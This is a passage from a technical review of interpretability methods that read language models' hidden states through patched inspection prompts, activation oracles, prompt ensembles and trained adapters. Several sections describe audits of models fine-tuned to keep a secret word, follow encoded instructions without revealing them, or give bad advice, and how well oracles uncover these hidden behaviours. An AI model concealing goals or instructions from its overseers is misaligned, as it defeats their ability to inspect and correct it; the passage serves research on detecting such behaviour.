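d = d_p + α(d_p − d_c)

In the example, d_p = −0.5 and d_c = −4, so d = −0.5 + 3.5α, and "Purple" wins when α exceeds about 0.14. The correction favours whichever answer did relatively better with the patch than without it, even if that answer was behind in both runs. Gong and colleagues prove this for any two tokens. Their proof covers only the arithmetic, so it doesn't guarantee that the difference between the runs comes from the content of the state.

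For answers of several tokens, the researchers tried two versions. In the Shared version, the control run receives the same generated words as the patched run, as it does in the relevancy score. In the Divided version, the control continues with its own words, so the two texts can drift apart and the difference between their logits no longer reflects only the patch. The Shared version was more stable, and they recommend it. It gave these show rates on the biased colour sets:

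| Model | Question, uncorrected | Question, BALOR | Examples, uncorrected | Examples, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.05% | 49.39% | 5.42% | 52.10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.10% | 71.66% | 14.24% | 69.77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.40% | 56.42% | 10.97% | 47.62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.20% | 73.45% | 18.41% | 68.90% |

The largest gain with the question prompt was 33 points, for Llama 3 8B. The paper calls this a relative improvement of 33%, but the score more than doubled. The correction also made the format matter much less. The difference in show rates between the question and the examples fell from 12 to 32 points without the correction to 2 to 9 points with it, as one would expect if much of the original difference came from preferences that the patched run and the control shared.

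Not every result is this good. With the question prompt, Llama 2 7B reached only 49.39% on colour, about the same as guessing or using the best prefix. On gender with examples, the same model reached 82.08% with the Internal-Evidence prefix and 37.74% with BALOR.

The strength α also needs choosing. On colour, the Shared version beat the uncorrected readings at every α tested from 0.4 to 4, while the Divided version sometimes did worse than them. The gains in the table match the best from this search, so gains on new nouns may be somewhat smaller.

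### When the correction goes too far

BALOR's scores are hard to interpret because the biased set contains only nouns for which the model chooses the primary colour in plain text, and the correct answer is always the secondary colour. A method that ignored the patched state and reversed the control's answer would therefore score close to 100% on the two-option questions.

BALOR can approach this behaviour when α is large. Suppose the source text describes a green broccoli, and the patched run gives "green" a logit of 5 and "purple" 2. The control again gives 6 and 2. The patched run could easily be less certain than the control, because a state inserted halfway through the model is an imperfect substitute for the typed word. Here d_p = −3 and d_c = −4, so the corrected lead of "purple" is

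d = −3 + α

The answer remains "green" up to α = 3. At α = 4, the highest value in the experiment, the logits are 1 for "green" and 2 for "purple". The model then gives the wrong colour, although the source text, the patched run and the control all favour "green".

The test could not detect this kind of error because it has no source prompts with the primary colour, though these would be simple to add. If BALOR then answered "purple" for the purple broccoli and "green" for the green one, its answers would have to depend on the patched states.

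The few-shot results are harder to explain by reversal alone. With an open answer, moving away from "green" doesn't lead to "purple" in particular, so show rates of 48% to 70% suggest that the patched states supplied the colour in many cases.

With an open answer, the formula can also promote an irrelevant token, because it applies to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose such a token has a logit of −1 in the patched run and −10 in the control. With α = 1, its new logit is 2 × (−1) + 10 = 8, which is higher than the 7 for "purple". The token is very unlikely in both runs, but the large difference between its logits raises its score. Allowing only tokens that are already plausible in the patched run would prevent this, but the published formula includes no such limit.

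The method also requires a noun to put in the control. Choosing one is easy when the researcher inspects the word "broccoli" in a known sentence, but much harder for the state at the end of a paragraph, which may combine a topic, a tone and a prediction of the next word. The researcher can always leave "x" in place, but then the control no longer measures what the model knows about the subject.

### Testing a reading against the reader's own knowledge

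Other experiments have looked for the same conflict with facts that a model learned in training, and in readers trained for the task. Li and colleagues, whose tests with invented people showed readers supplying their own facts, also gave some of these people attributes that their names suggest. A trained reader correctly named the country of origin for 72% of them, but a model given only the name, with no patched states and no knowledge of the biographies, was right for 36%.

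They then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new model on the shuffled biographies. The trained reader's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Overall, readings of the new model's states matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. The reader evidently recovered the names from the states and then gave typical answers for those names, much as a model gives "green" for broccoli.

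*Activation Oracles* provides contrary evidence. One of its tests uses 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word isn't in the source prompt, and the oracle's training included no states from fine-tuned models. The paper reports that the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internal states. If the 20 words are all different, an oracle that always gave the same word would be right at most 5% of the time, so much of the 21% must come from the patched states. Wording played a part here too, as the researchers wrote two questions for each test and used the one that did better on a validation set.

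The reader's prior remains even when the prompt asks no question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to describe a state in free text and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The prompt is always the same and doesn't ask about anything specific, yet the descriptions contain invented details. The descriptions are usually right about the theme, but for a text about a dynasty, one might name a king from that dynasty whom the text never mentions.

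Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured both the information and the invention in such descriptions. To test for information specific to a state, they paired texts that share most of their words but differ in one answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model had to say who lent the book, using only a description of the state. The score compares the probability of the correct answer y given the right description with its probability given the description of the other text:

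score = log [P(y | matching description) / P(y | description of the similar text)]

A description that mentions only the loan scores zero, even if it is accurate. The descriptions scored above zero from the start and reached 1.2 to 2.4 after a few hundred training updates. At those scores, the correct answer is roughly 3 to 11 times as probable with the matching description as with the other one.

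A judge compared the individual claims in the descriptions with the source text and found that 76% to 93% were unsupported or contradicted, depending on which of the four readers released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues was used. One text gave a singer's stage name and real name, and a description of it correctly identified a statement about a real name but supplied several false names. An unsupported claim isn't always a wrong reading, because a state can contain plans or inferences that the text doesn't express, but the false names are harder to defend on those grounds.

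The paired texts suggest a better control for inspection prompts than a run without a patch. A researcher could patch in states from "Here is a purple broccoli" and "Here is a green broccoli" and compare the logits for "purple". Both runs contain a patched state, the same noun and the same question, so their biases should largely cancel, and the remaining difference should mostly reflect the colour. The researcher does not have to guess what to type in place of "x" but does have to know which detail to change.

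Another approach separates reading the hidden state from answering the question. A model given "The color of x is green or purple?" must do both at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train one model to reconstruct the source text from a single state without seeing the question. A second model then answers the question from the reconstruction alone. If the reconstruction mentions a purple broccoli and the answer is still "green", the second step failed. The question can no longer influence the reading, although the first model can still invent plausible details to fill gaps in the text.

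A reading can be faithful to the state and still add nothing to what a person could learn from the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with predictions about behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. A second model saw the original transcript and had to estimate whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

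None of the three tools improved predictions over the transcript alone. This held for two inspected models and three families of predictor. The researchers revised the prompts by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but neither helped.

The readings affected the predictions, but they misled the predictor or missed the relevant information often enough to offset the cases where they helped. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between the two. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The test is therefore harder than recovering a colour or a name, since a reader could describe a state correctly and still leave the predictor to work out what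 caused the behaviour.

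## Combining several inspection prompts

If one wording favours "green" and another favours "purple", a researcher can run both and combine the results. Li and colleagues reworded their inspection prompts in four ways that kept the meaning. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average performance fell by only 0.014 for untrained readings and 0.044 for a trained reader. But on one task, naming a food from a country, a slight rewording cut performance by as much as 60%. A researcher who used only that wording would have drawn very different conclusions about the same hidden states.

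Li and colleagues averaged the prompts' scores to measure how sensitive the method is to wording. A prompt ensemble instead combines the prompts' readings into a single answer for each hidden state.

### Four ways to combine readings

The simplest method is to average probabilities. If prompt k gives token t the probability p_k(t), an ensemble of K prompts gives it

p̄(t) = (1/K) Σ p_k(t)

This suits single-token answers and questions with listed options, because every prompt scores the same candidates. It can also produce longer text if all K runs continue from the same words after each step. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when the components are evaluated on the same text and combined with fixed weights, the ensemble's divergence (roughly, how far its output distribution shifts) is at most the weighted average of the components' divergences.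 The ensemble can still be less stable than its best component.

Voting counts only the top answer from each prompt, so it suits short answers from a fixed set. With free text, the researcher also needs a rule for deciding when two descriptions count as the same answer. Voting ignores how probable each answer was. Suppose the only options are "purple" and "green", and three prompts give "purple" probabilities of 45%, 45% and 90%. Voting selects "green" by two to one, while averaging gives "purple" 60%.

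A third method keeps only the tokens that rank highly under every prompt. This works for lists of single tokens, such as those from repetition prompts. It would mostly keep words like "the" and "of" if applied to whole descriptions.

For free text, the researcher can give all the readings to another language model and ask which is the most coherent. This model can match descriptions that mean the same thing in different words, but its choice is also affected by its own biases about what a good reading looks like.

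### What averaging can remove

Averaging helps most when the prompts make different mistakes. Let each prompt's probability for an answer differ from that of an ideal reading by an error with standard deviation σ, and let the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error combines K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

Var = (1/K²)[Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

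For σ = 0.10, ρ = 0.5 and K = 5, the variance is 0.006, so the standard deviation falls from 0.10 to only about 0.077. Five prompts with uncorrelated errors would reduce it to 0.045. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of prompts would leave a standard deviation of 0.071, because the term ρσ² doesn't depend on K.

The formula also leaves out any average error that all the prompts share. If each prompt tends to put "purple" 0.10 too low, their average tends to as well.

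Inspection prompts probably share much of their error because the same model runs all of them. For example, the model associates broccoli with green however the question is phrased. If every prompt uses "x" as its placeholder and is patched at the same late layer, the prompts also share the contamination. Changing the placeholder, format and demonstrations should lower ρ more than replacing a few words, but prompts that differ too much no longer elicit the same information. Subtracting an unpatched control, as BALOR does, can remove some of the shared error that averaging does not.

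### When a vote makes the answer worse

Voting has a similar limit, and it can also reduce accuracy. *Augur* (2026), which describes a system for simulating reactions to product and policy changes, calculates the accuracy of a panel of three model judges. If each judge is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The gain over a single judge is p(2p − 1)(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below.

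For five prompts and two possible answers, the majority is right if at least three prompts are:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Accuracy of each prompt | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |

For nouns with a strong prior, accuracy can be well below one half. On the biased colour set, Llama 3 8B gave the correct colour in 23.4% of its readings. Five independent prompts with that accuracy would produce a correct majority only about 9% of the time.

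These figures assume two possible answers. With many possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread out.

The figures also assume that errors are independent. *Augur* notes that the panel's accuracy moves back towards that of a single judge as the errors become more correlated. It also proves that a vote among models trained to copy one teacher is no more accurate than the teacher once the copies are good enough. A similar limit applies to several prompts run on one model. If the five prompts have an average accuracy of 60%, they could all be right about the same 60% of states and wrong about the rest, in which case voting would leave accuracy at 60%.

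Agreement between prompts is weak evidence that their answers are right. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested voting among paraphrased prompts on ordinary text labelling, without patched states. For GPT-4o mini, its reliability measure averaged 0.71 with one prompt, nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. According to the paper, this greater consistency doesn't necessarily make the labels more correct.

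Combining prompts by majority vote can make answers more consistent but less accurate. If independent prompts are each right 20% of the time on a two-option question, two of them agree 68% of the time. Two separate five-prompt votes would agree 89% of the time, but each would be right only 6% of the time.

Jo ran into this kind of failure with an activation oracle. Before changing the question about the car wash, Jo asked "What answer is this model going to give?" at five token positions and took a majority vote over the readings. The vote was correct for 3 of 16 responses, the same as a reading from a single position. For 10 of the 16, at least four of the five votes were "no answer". The errors were consistent across positions, so there was almost no noise for voting to remove.

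Jo's later results also show that a majority vote among different questions would have done worse than the best question alone, unless the vote ignored vague answers. The three questions gave 2, 7 and 11 correct readings out of 16. A majority can be correct only if at least one of the two weaker questions is correct, which is possible for at most 2 + 7 = 9 responses. Jo recommends testing every wording on states where the answer is known, which lets a researcher drop bad prompts before the vote.

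### Asking the same question twenty times

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used agreement among repeated answers to estimate how far to trust a reading. They ran four oracles on the secret-word test from *Activation Oracles*, which has 20 possible words. They asked each question twenty times with random sampling, took the most frequent answer, and used its share of the samples as the confidence.

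In one example, the hidden word was "blue". A correct reading had a share of 75% and an incorrect one had 10%. When asked to rate its own confidence, the oracle wrote 100% both times.

Among the methods for free-text answers, this share gave the best-calibrated confidence, meaning it came closest to the actual rate of correct answers. It needed only five labelled secret words to set the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. When the researchers already knew the 20 candidates, scoring each one directly was more accurate than free text on every oracle, and more than doubled the accuracy on at least one. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the correct word.

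All twenty samples use the same wording of one question, so their agreement shows how consistently the oracle gives an answer under that wording. The experiment used three questions, but only one per case. Spreading the twenty samples over several wordings would also reveal disagreement caused by the prompt. The share of samples that agree would then need its own calibration test, because the published result applies to repeated samples of one question.

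Counting votes in free text was also easier here than it would be in most audits. Torrielli and colleagues reduced each output to the first word in it that matched a list of 20 candidates, or to its first word if none matched. Without such a list, a researcher would need another way to group the answers.

They also describe a filter by Bauer and colleagues (2026), which samples several answers and keeps only those above a threshold of agreement. A filter like this can remove made-up details that vary between answers, but not an error that the reader repeats, such as the "no answer" votes in Jo's test.

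### Swapping the order of two options

A two-option question asked in both orders, as in the purple broccoli test by Gong and colleagues, is a small prompt ensemble. Averaging the two scores removes any advantage from option order, but as the table below shows, the average can't distinguish a model that chooses by position from one that guesses.

| Behaviour | Correct option first | Correct option second | Average | Correct in both orders |
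|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Reads half the states, otherwise picks the first option | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Balancing the order makes the score fairer, but it doesn't make the answers in the first row informative.

Choosing by position may explain why ten scores in Gong and colleagues' table for two-option prompts are exactly 50.00%. Eight of these are among the 32 scores for the age task. Their table for few-shot prompts, which list no options, contains no scores of exactly 50.00%. Gong and colleagues don't discuss these scores, so the link to option position is an inference. Some could be coincidence, because the age list is short. With 45 nouns in both orders, random guessing would give exactly 45 correct answers out of 90 about 8% of the time, and a smaller set would make an exact half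 more likely. Publishing the score for each order would show whether position explains them.

Gong and colleagues selected biased nouns by requiring a correct answer with the options in both orders. Under this rule, a model that always picks the first option would score zero.

Donnelly and colleagues averaged the oracle's scores instead of counting its answers, which can preserve information that position bias would otherwise hide. If the state contributes 0.5 towards the correct option and position shifts the score by 3, the oracle's answer changes when the options are swapped. Counting then gives 50%, while the average score still favours the correct option.

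### Three repetition prompts and a judge

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025) combines several prompts. It studies models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking, and tries to recover the subject from their internal vectors.

The researchers run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 texts, which are unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they subtract the original model's middle-layer state from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences. They then read each average difference as follows:

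1. They rescale the vector to the typical length of a hidden state and multiply it by one of 30 strengths, from 0.5 to 200.
2. They patch it into the final "?" of three repetition prompts. The demonstrations repeat "man", "1135" and "hello" in the first, "bear", "42" and "blue" in the second, and "921", "target" and "anna" in the third.
3. They keep only the tokens that are among the 16,384 most probable under all three prompts.
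4. They give the resulting token lists to GPT-5 mini, which chooses the strength with the largest set of tokens that fit together in meaning. It compares ten strengths at a time, then picks among the winners.

The researchers added the second and third prompts because the choice of demonstration tokens strongly affected the output, and those tokens sometimes appeared in it. This seems to conflict with the finding by Ghandeharioun and colleagues that five random repetition prompts gave similar results. But they compared only the most probable token, and the similarity was clearest in the upper layers. The newer procedure examines the top 20 tokens, patches at the middle layer, and uses a difference between states, which is further from what the model normally processes.

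The filter in step 3 is loose. For a Llama 3 model, 16,384 tokens are about an eighth of the vocabulary, so a common word such as "hello" could pass under all three prompts. The filter also can't remove an artifact that all the prompts share. In an example from a model trained to love cats, the most probable token is an arrow, at 95%. "Cat" ranks fifth, at about 1% at most, and "tiger" and "kitty" rank lower. The arrow follows "?" in the pattern, and it passes the filter because all three prompts contain arrows. Averaging the probabilities would also have kept it at the top.

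According to a footnote in the paper, the source code for *Patchscopes* ends the repetition prompt at "?", as the published template does, so the output is read from that position. When the researchers ended the prompt with "?→" instead, the model almost always predicted "?".

The whole procedure finds relevant information. At the best position for each model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning subject. A grader model classified the tokens three times in shuffled order, and a token counted only if it was classified as relevant all three times. These repeated classifications are another small ensemble, which protects against the effect of token order.

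An AI agent with access to these readings identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. But the first agent also had logit lens results and samples of text generated with the difference vector added. The paper tests different layers and graders but reports no comparison of three repetition prompts with one, so it doesn't show how much combining the prompts helped.

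### The risk of selecting for plausibility

The judge in step 4 chooses the list whose tokens fit together best, and a coherent list can be wrong. Suppose a vector contains nothing relevant, but at any given strength it has a 5% chance of producing a list that looks like a topic. If the 30 strengths were independent, the chance of at least one such list would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Neighbouring strengths give similar lists, so the true figure would be lower. The judge would still be more likely to find a convincing list than a researcher who fixed the strength in advance.

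Selection can also leave out part of a correct reading. If a vector encodes both a subject and a tendency to give reckless advice about it, the subject may produce the tidier list of words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the example tokens include "stocks", "options" and "investments", which reveal the subject but give little indication of the advice's quality.

The procedure has some protection against this. The judge chooses from the token lists and, as the paper describes the step, isn't told the fine-tuning subject. This makes its choice fairer than the one in InSPEcT, where Kongsomjit and colleagues chose layers by comparing the readings with the correct answers. The researchers also read the average states of both models as baselines and found far fewer relevant tokens than in the differences, so the judge's preference for coherent lists can't explain the main result.

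Those baselines show that the relevant tokens come from the difference vector. They don't show how often the judge finds a convincing topic in a vector that has none, because an average state has content of its own. For another experiment, the researchers took the difference between the states at two random positions in chat data. Running the full reading procedure on such vectors would estimate the false alarm rate more directly.

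Graders also disagree about which list is best. The researchers repeated the choice of strength with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 and found no systematic difference between the three graders, but the correlations between their choices on individual vectors were only 0.46 to 0.65. Krippendorff's α, a measure of their overall agreement, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the loose instruction to look for coherent tokens, and suggest showing the agent the lists from several strengths. That would let a reader see whether a topic appears across a range of strengths or only at one.

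*Superscopes* (2025) similarly selects among outputs, but without combining prompts. It multiplies a hidden state by several factors before patching and looks for the most interpretable result. In its tests on short names, including "Alexander The Great" and "Red Hot Chili Peppers", amplification recovered a name up to two layers earlier than an ordinary reading. But anyone who knows the source text can recognise the expected name, and a large enough factor might make the model complete a fragment as the most famous name that contains it. Amplifying a state from "Catherine the Great" by the same factors would be a useful control. If "Alexander" appeared there too, the original Alexander result would be weak evidence that the state already identified him.

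### The missing comparison

A short literature search found no experiment that compares one inspection prompt with a combination of prompts on the same patched states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left to future work how best to use a given prompt and whether to use few-shot prompts or instructions. The case for combining prompts therefore rests on the general arithmetic of averaging and on tests with ordinary text.

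A direct test would keep the hidden states, layers and placeholder fixed and read each state with perhaps ten prompts. The errors of the individual prompts would give an estimate of ρ, and therefore of how much averaging could help. Separating the states where the prior is right from those where it is wrong would show whether the ensemble recovers information or only strengthens the prior.

The ensemble should also be compared with a baseline given the same compute budget, since ten prompts require ten runs. The baseline could be ten samples from a single prompt, or the single prompt that did best on separate validation states. *Activation Oracles* chose between its two questions in the second way. Choosing a prompt requires extra runs only once, while an ensemble requires them for every state it reads.

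## Learned prompts and trained readers

A researcher who combines ten prompts still has to write all ten. Training can replace some of that work by fitting one part of the procedure to examples and keeping the rest fixed. Pal and colleagues trained the prompt and kept the model and the hidden states fixed. Pepper and colleagues kept the model and the question fixed and trained a small map that changes the vector before the patch. *Activation Oracles* keeps the layout of the prompt and trains the model that reads it.

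### A learned prompt against hand-written ones

Pal and colleagues were among the first to measure directly how much the prompt matters. They took 1,000 hidden states from GPT-J, each from a point where the model had correctly predicted the next token. They then tried to recover the next four tokens of the model's output from each state.

They wrote four prompts by hand and patched the state into the last token of each, at the layer the state came from. One prompt is "The multi-tokens present here are", followed by an open quotation mark. Another is a polite request for more information. Of the other two, one introduces a list of the concepts in the state, and the other introduces a description of a single concept.

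The learned prompt is a soft prompt of ten vectors, with a separate set for each of GPT-J's 28 layers. The researchers trained these vectors on 10,000 examples to bring the patched run's token probabilities as close as possible to the source run's. They trained on the second upcoming token, which is "York" in the Madison Square Garden example.

The table shows how often each method's top token matched the model's own at the method's best layer. The linear map is a trained matrix that estimates a later token's final state without a prompt.

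| Upcoming token | Learned prompt | Hand-written prompts | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Second | 48.4% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Third | 43.7% | 30.0% | 19.0% |
| Fourth | 46.9% | 36.5% | 15.8% |

The tie on the first token is uninformative because accuracy on that token peaks at the last layer, where the prompt makes no difference. On the second token, the learned prompt was more than twice as accurate as the hand-written ones. Anyone who had tried only the hand-written prompts would have badly underestimated what the states contain. But Pal and colleagues give a single score for all four hand-written prompts, so the results don't show how much accuracy varied among them.

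The text of the prompt also helps the model. The test for the second token adds the correct first token to the prompt, so the prompt includes "New" when the model has to produce "York". A simple table of which token most often follows another gets 20.1% on this test, almost the same as the hand-written prompts. The added text probably also explains why those prompts do better on later tokens, when the prompt includes more of the right answer. The linear map gets no added text, and its accuracy falls.

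Some of the learned prompt's advantage may be unrelated to the patched state. Three of the hand-written prompts end with an open quotation mark or bracket, so after "New" the model might close it. The learned prompt can avoid this format and make GPT-J continue ordinary text more naturally. Running the learned prompt without a patched state would measure this effect, but the paper doesn't include that control. However, second-token accuracy peaked for states from the middle layers, which a better format alone wouldn't easily explain.

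The learned prompt is also narrower than a written one. It can extract upcoming tokens, but a researcher can't reword it to ask about a currency or a tone. Soft prompts trained on the third or fourth token did poorly even on the second.

### A trained map before the patch

Pepper and colleagues kept the question "What is the meaning of X?" and trained an adapter, a function f that transforms the vector before it replaces the placeholder's embedding. One of the simplest adapters multiplies the vector by a number α and adds a fixed vector b:

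f(h) = αh + b

The training data consists of vectors paired with labels. Some of the vectors are sparse autoencoder features that a language model labeled. One set of these, from the interpretability company Goodfire, has 45,418 features for Llama 3.1 8B. Another comes from Llama Scope, a public collection of autoencoders.

The researchers made a third set themselves from 49,637 Wikipedia topics. They ran the model on "Tell me about [topic]", took the final token's state at layer 19, and subtracted the average over all topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote roughly 17 descriptions of each topic.

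Training adjusts the adapter to make the correct label a more probable continuation of the prompt. The table compares several adapters on Llama Scope features held out from training. A lower loss means the model gave the correct labels a higher probability.

| Adapter | Trained numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None: h | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale only: αh | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scale and bias: αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 |
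| With a small matrix term: αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Full matrix: Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

Adding b accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement. Since b is the same for every vector, it carries no information about the one being inspected and works much like a one-token soft prompt. Most of the improvement in loss therefore comes from showing the model what labels usually look like.

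To find out what b contributes on its own, Pepper and colleagues gave trained adapters a vector of zeros. The Goodfire adapter produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". The Wikipedia adapter produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Both outputs are fluent and match the style of the training labels, even though the input contained nothing to describe.

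In another test, they trained an adapter on labels in capital letters. When they scaled the input vector to a strength of 0.5, every description came out in capitals, compared with only 1.4% at 5.5. Accuracy was highest at 2.1. The bias supplies the form and a default answer, and the input vector has to be strong enough to override that default.

### Labels decide what the adapter reads

A low loss could come from imitating the labels' style well, so the accuracy tests matter more. For a feature, the model writes short conversations to match the description, and the hit rate is the share of those conversations that activate the feature. For a topic, a search program looks for the closest match among all the topics. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with each method allowed six vector strengths.

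| Adapter | Hit rate, Goodfire features | Correct topic, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| αh + b, trained on Goodfire features | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| αh + b, trained on Wikipedia topics | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Wh + b, trained on Wikipedia topics | 32.0% | 93.7% |

The adapter trained on Goodfire features had a higher hit rate than the labels it learned from, which scored 50.8%, or 56.1% with five paraphrases added. This is possible because errors in individual labels partly cancel when an adapter learns from thousands of them.

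But the gains depend heavily on the training data. The Goodfire adapter identified only 8.4% of topics, and the best adapter for topics did worse on features than no adapter. A full-matrix adapter has enough parameters to specialize in one kind of vector, while the simpler adapter transfers better.

The training data also affects which aspect of a state the adapter reads. Pepper and colleagues returned to the questions with an unstated intermediate name, such as "Plato". An adapter trained on topics found the name at least once for 91.0% of the questions, and one trained on Llama Scope features did so for 66.4%, compared with 56.4% without training. The feature adapter often described the current token instead, presumably because many of its training labels describe tokens. The states and the question were the same for both adapters, so the training labels changed which aspect was read, as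 rewording a hand-written prompt does.

Among the questions where both the untrained template and the topic adapter found the name, it appeared in 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions and 0.38% of the untrained template's. The name is still rare, but much easier to notice. Some of the increase could come from the adapter's tendency to name famous people and things. Counting how often "Plato" appears in descriptions for unrelated questions would test this, but the paper doesn't report that count.

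Pepper and colleagues used a single template. The adapter may work only with that wording, since training fitted b to it. They suggest training on a variety of questions that would each bring out a different aspect of the vector.

They also fine-tuned the reading model on the same labels, using LoRA, a technique that adds small trained matrices to a frozen model. On topics, LoRA got 81.6% right and the adapter 82.9%, without a choice of strengths. On Goodfire features, LoRA had a hit rate of 62.3% and the adapter 59.2%. With the same labels, training the reader worked about as well as training the adapter to change the vector.

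### Fine-tuning a reader on many questions

*Activation Oracles* uses LoRA too, but trains the reader on about a million examples with many different questions. Its prompt gives the source layer, one "?" for each vector, and then a question:

`Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?`

The oracle adds each vector to the placeholder's state instead of replacing that state. If h is the state at "?" after the second layer and v is the vector under inspection, the new state is

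h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The factor ‖h‖/‖v‖ gives the inserted vector the same length as the placeholder's state, so vectors from different layers are inserted at a consistent strength. The researchers switched to addition because, with replacement after the second layer, the placeholder's states grew to about 100,000 times their original length during training. Addition keeps the original "?" in the sum, so it could still contaminate the answer. But the same "?" appears in every training example, so the reader can presumably learn to discount it.

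The training examples are of three kinds:

- 600,000 ask for the tokens before or after the inspected ones.
- 336,000 ask yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review is negative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 paraphrases of the question for each task.
- 64,000 ask about a chat model's system prompt, for example the tone it sets.

Oracles match or beat the best earlier method on three of the paper's four main tests. Besides the secret-word test, one test uses models that follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used internal states. In another test, the oracle had to identify which gender a model had learned to assume for its user, and it was right about 97% of the time.

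The fourth test used models trained to give bad advice on money, health or extreme sports. The oracle received the differences between the states of the original and fine-tuned models and answered one fixed question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An AI agent that used its answers scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject but not that the advice was bad. An agent that used the earlier procedure, with three repetition prompts and a judge, scored about the same. That procedure required a search for the right vector strength, while the oracle needed no tuning for the task. This is good evidence that training can reduce the work of designing a prompt.

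Oracles did worse on facts about invented people. The researchers shuffled these facts so that they couldn't be guessed from a person's name. Accuracy on open questions rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open-weight models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

The comparison with untrained models exaggerates how much the oracle has learned about reading states. On seven yes/no tasks outside the training data, untrained models scored close to chance, but they had to use the oracle's unusual prompt. The paper says these low scores probably reflect sensitivity to the prompt's format. A fairer comparison would give the untrained models a prompt that suits them.

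*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the training on another model, Qwen2.5 7B. On three of those seven tasks, the new oracle scored 92.5% for language, 85.3% for news topics and 84.1% for singular or plural, where chance is 50%. The training method therefore works outside the original experiments, at least on questions of a familiar type.

### How far the oracle paper tests wording

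*Activation Oracles* doesn't report a direct test of question wording. Comparing the two hand-written questions for each secret-keeping test could have provided one, but the paper gives only the better result. On the yes/no tasks, the researchers asked about every example three times with randomly chosen paraphrases and combined the three in the published scores.

In the experiment with invented people, oracles scored higher on yes/no questions like "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" than on the open question about her favourite sport, though guessing alone would get half of the yes/no answers right.

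By contrast, the models under inspection, when asked in plain text, answered more than 80% of the open questions correctly but only about 55% of the yes/no questions. For the Llama and Qwen models, the oracle did better on the yes/no questions than the model whose states it was reading. A model can therefore retrieve a fact when asked one question but not another, even without patching.

The choice of hidden states can matter as much as the question. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts found 4.4% of the secret words when it was given the states of the whole source prompt, and 21.6% when it was given a single state at the start of the assistant's turn. Without known answers to check against, a researcher would have no easy way to find that position.

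### Better training questions

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make oracles less vague and less likely to make things up. They suspected that training questions about system prompts contributed to both problems, because an oracle learns to guess when the state doesn't contain the answer.

Their replacement questions come from the inspected model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a written chain of reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the states at that point should plausibly contain the answer. For example, the states might show that the model is about to reconsider a step.

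Bauer and colleagues also made three smaller changes:

- They took more of the training text from the inspected model's own output.
- They gave the oracle states from five neighbouring layers, from 21 to 25.
- They doubled the strength of the inserted vectors.

They measured progress with AObench, a set of tests they built for oracles, with scores adjusted so that chance is zero. The original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new recipe scored 0.435. Replacing only the questions about system prompts, which were a small part of the original training data, raised the score to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. The choice of training questions can therefore strongly affect a reader.

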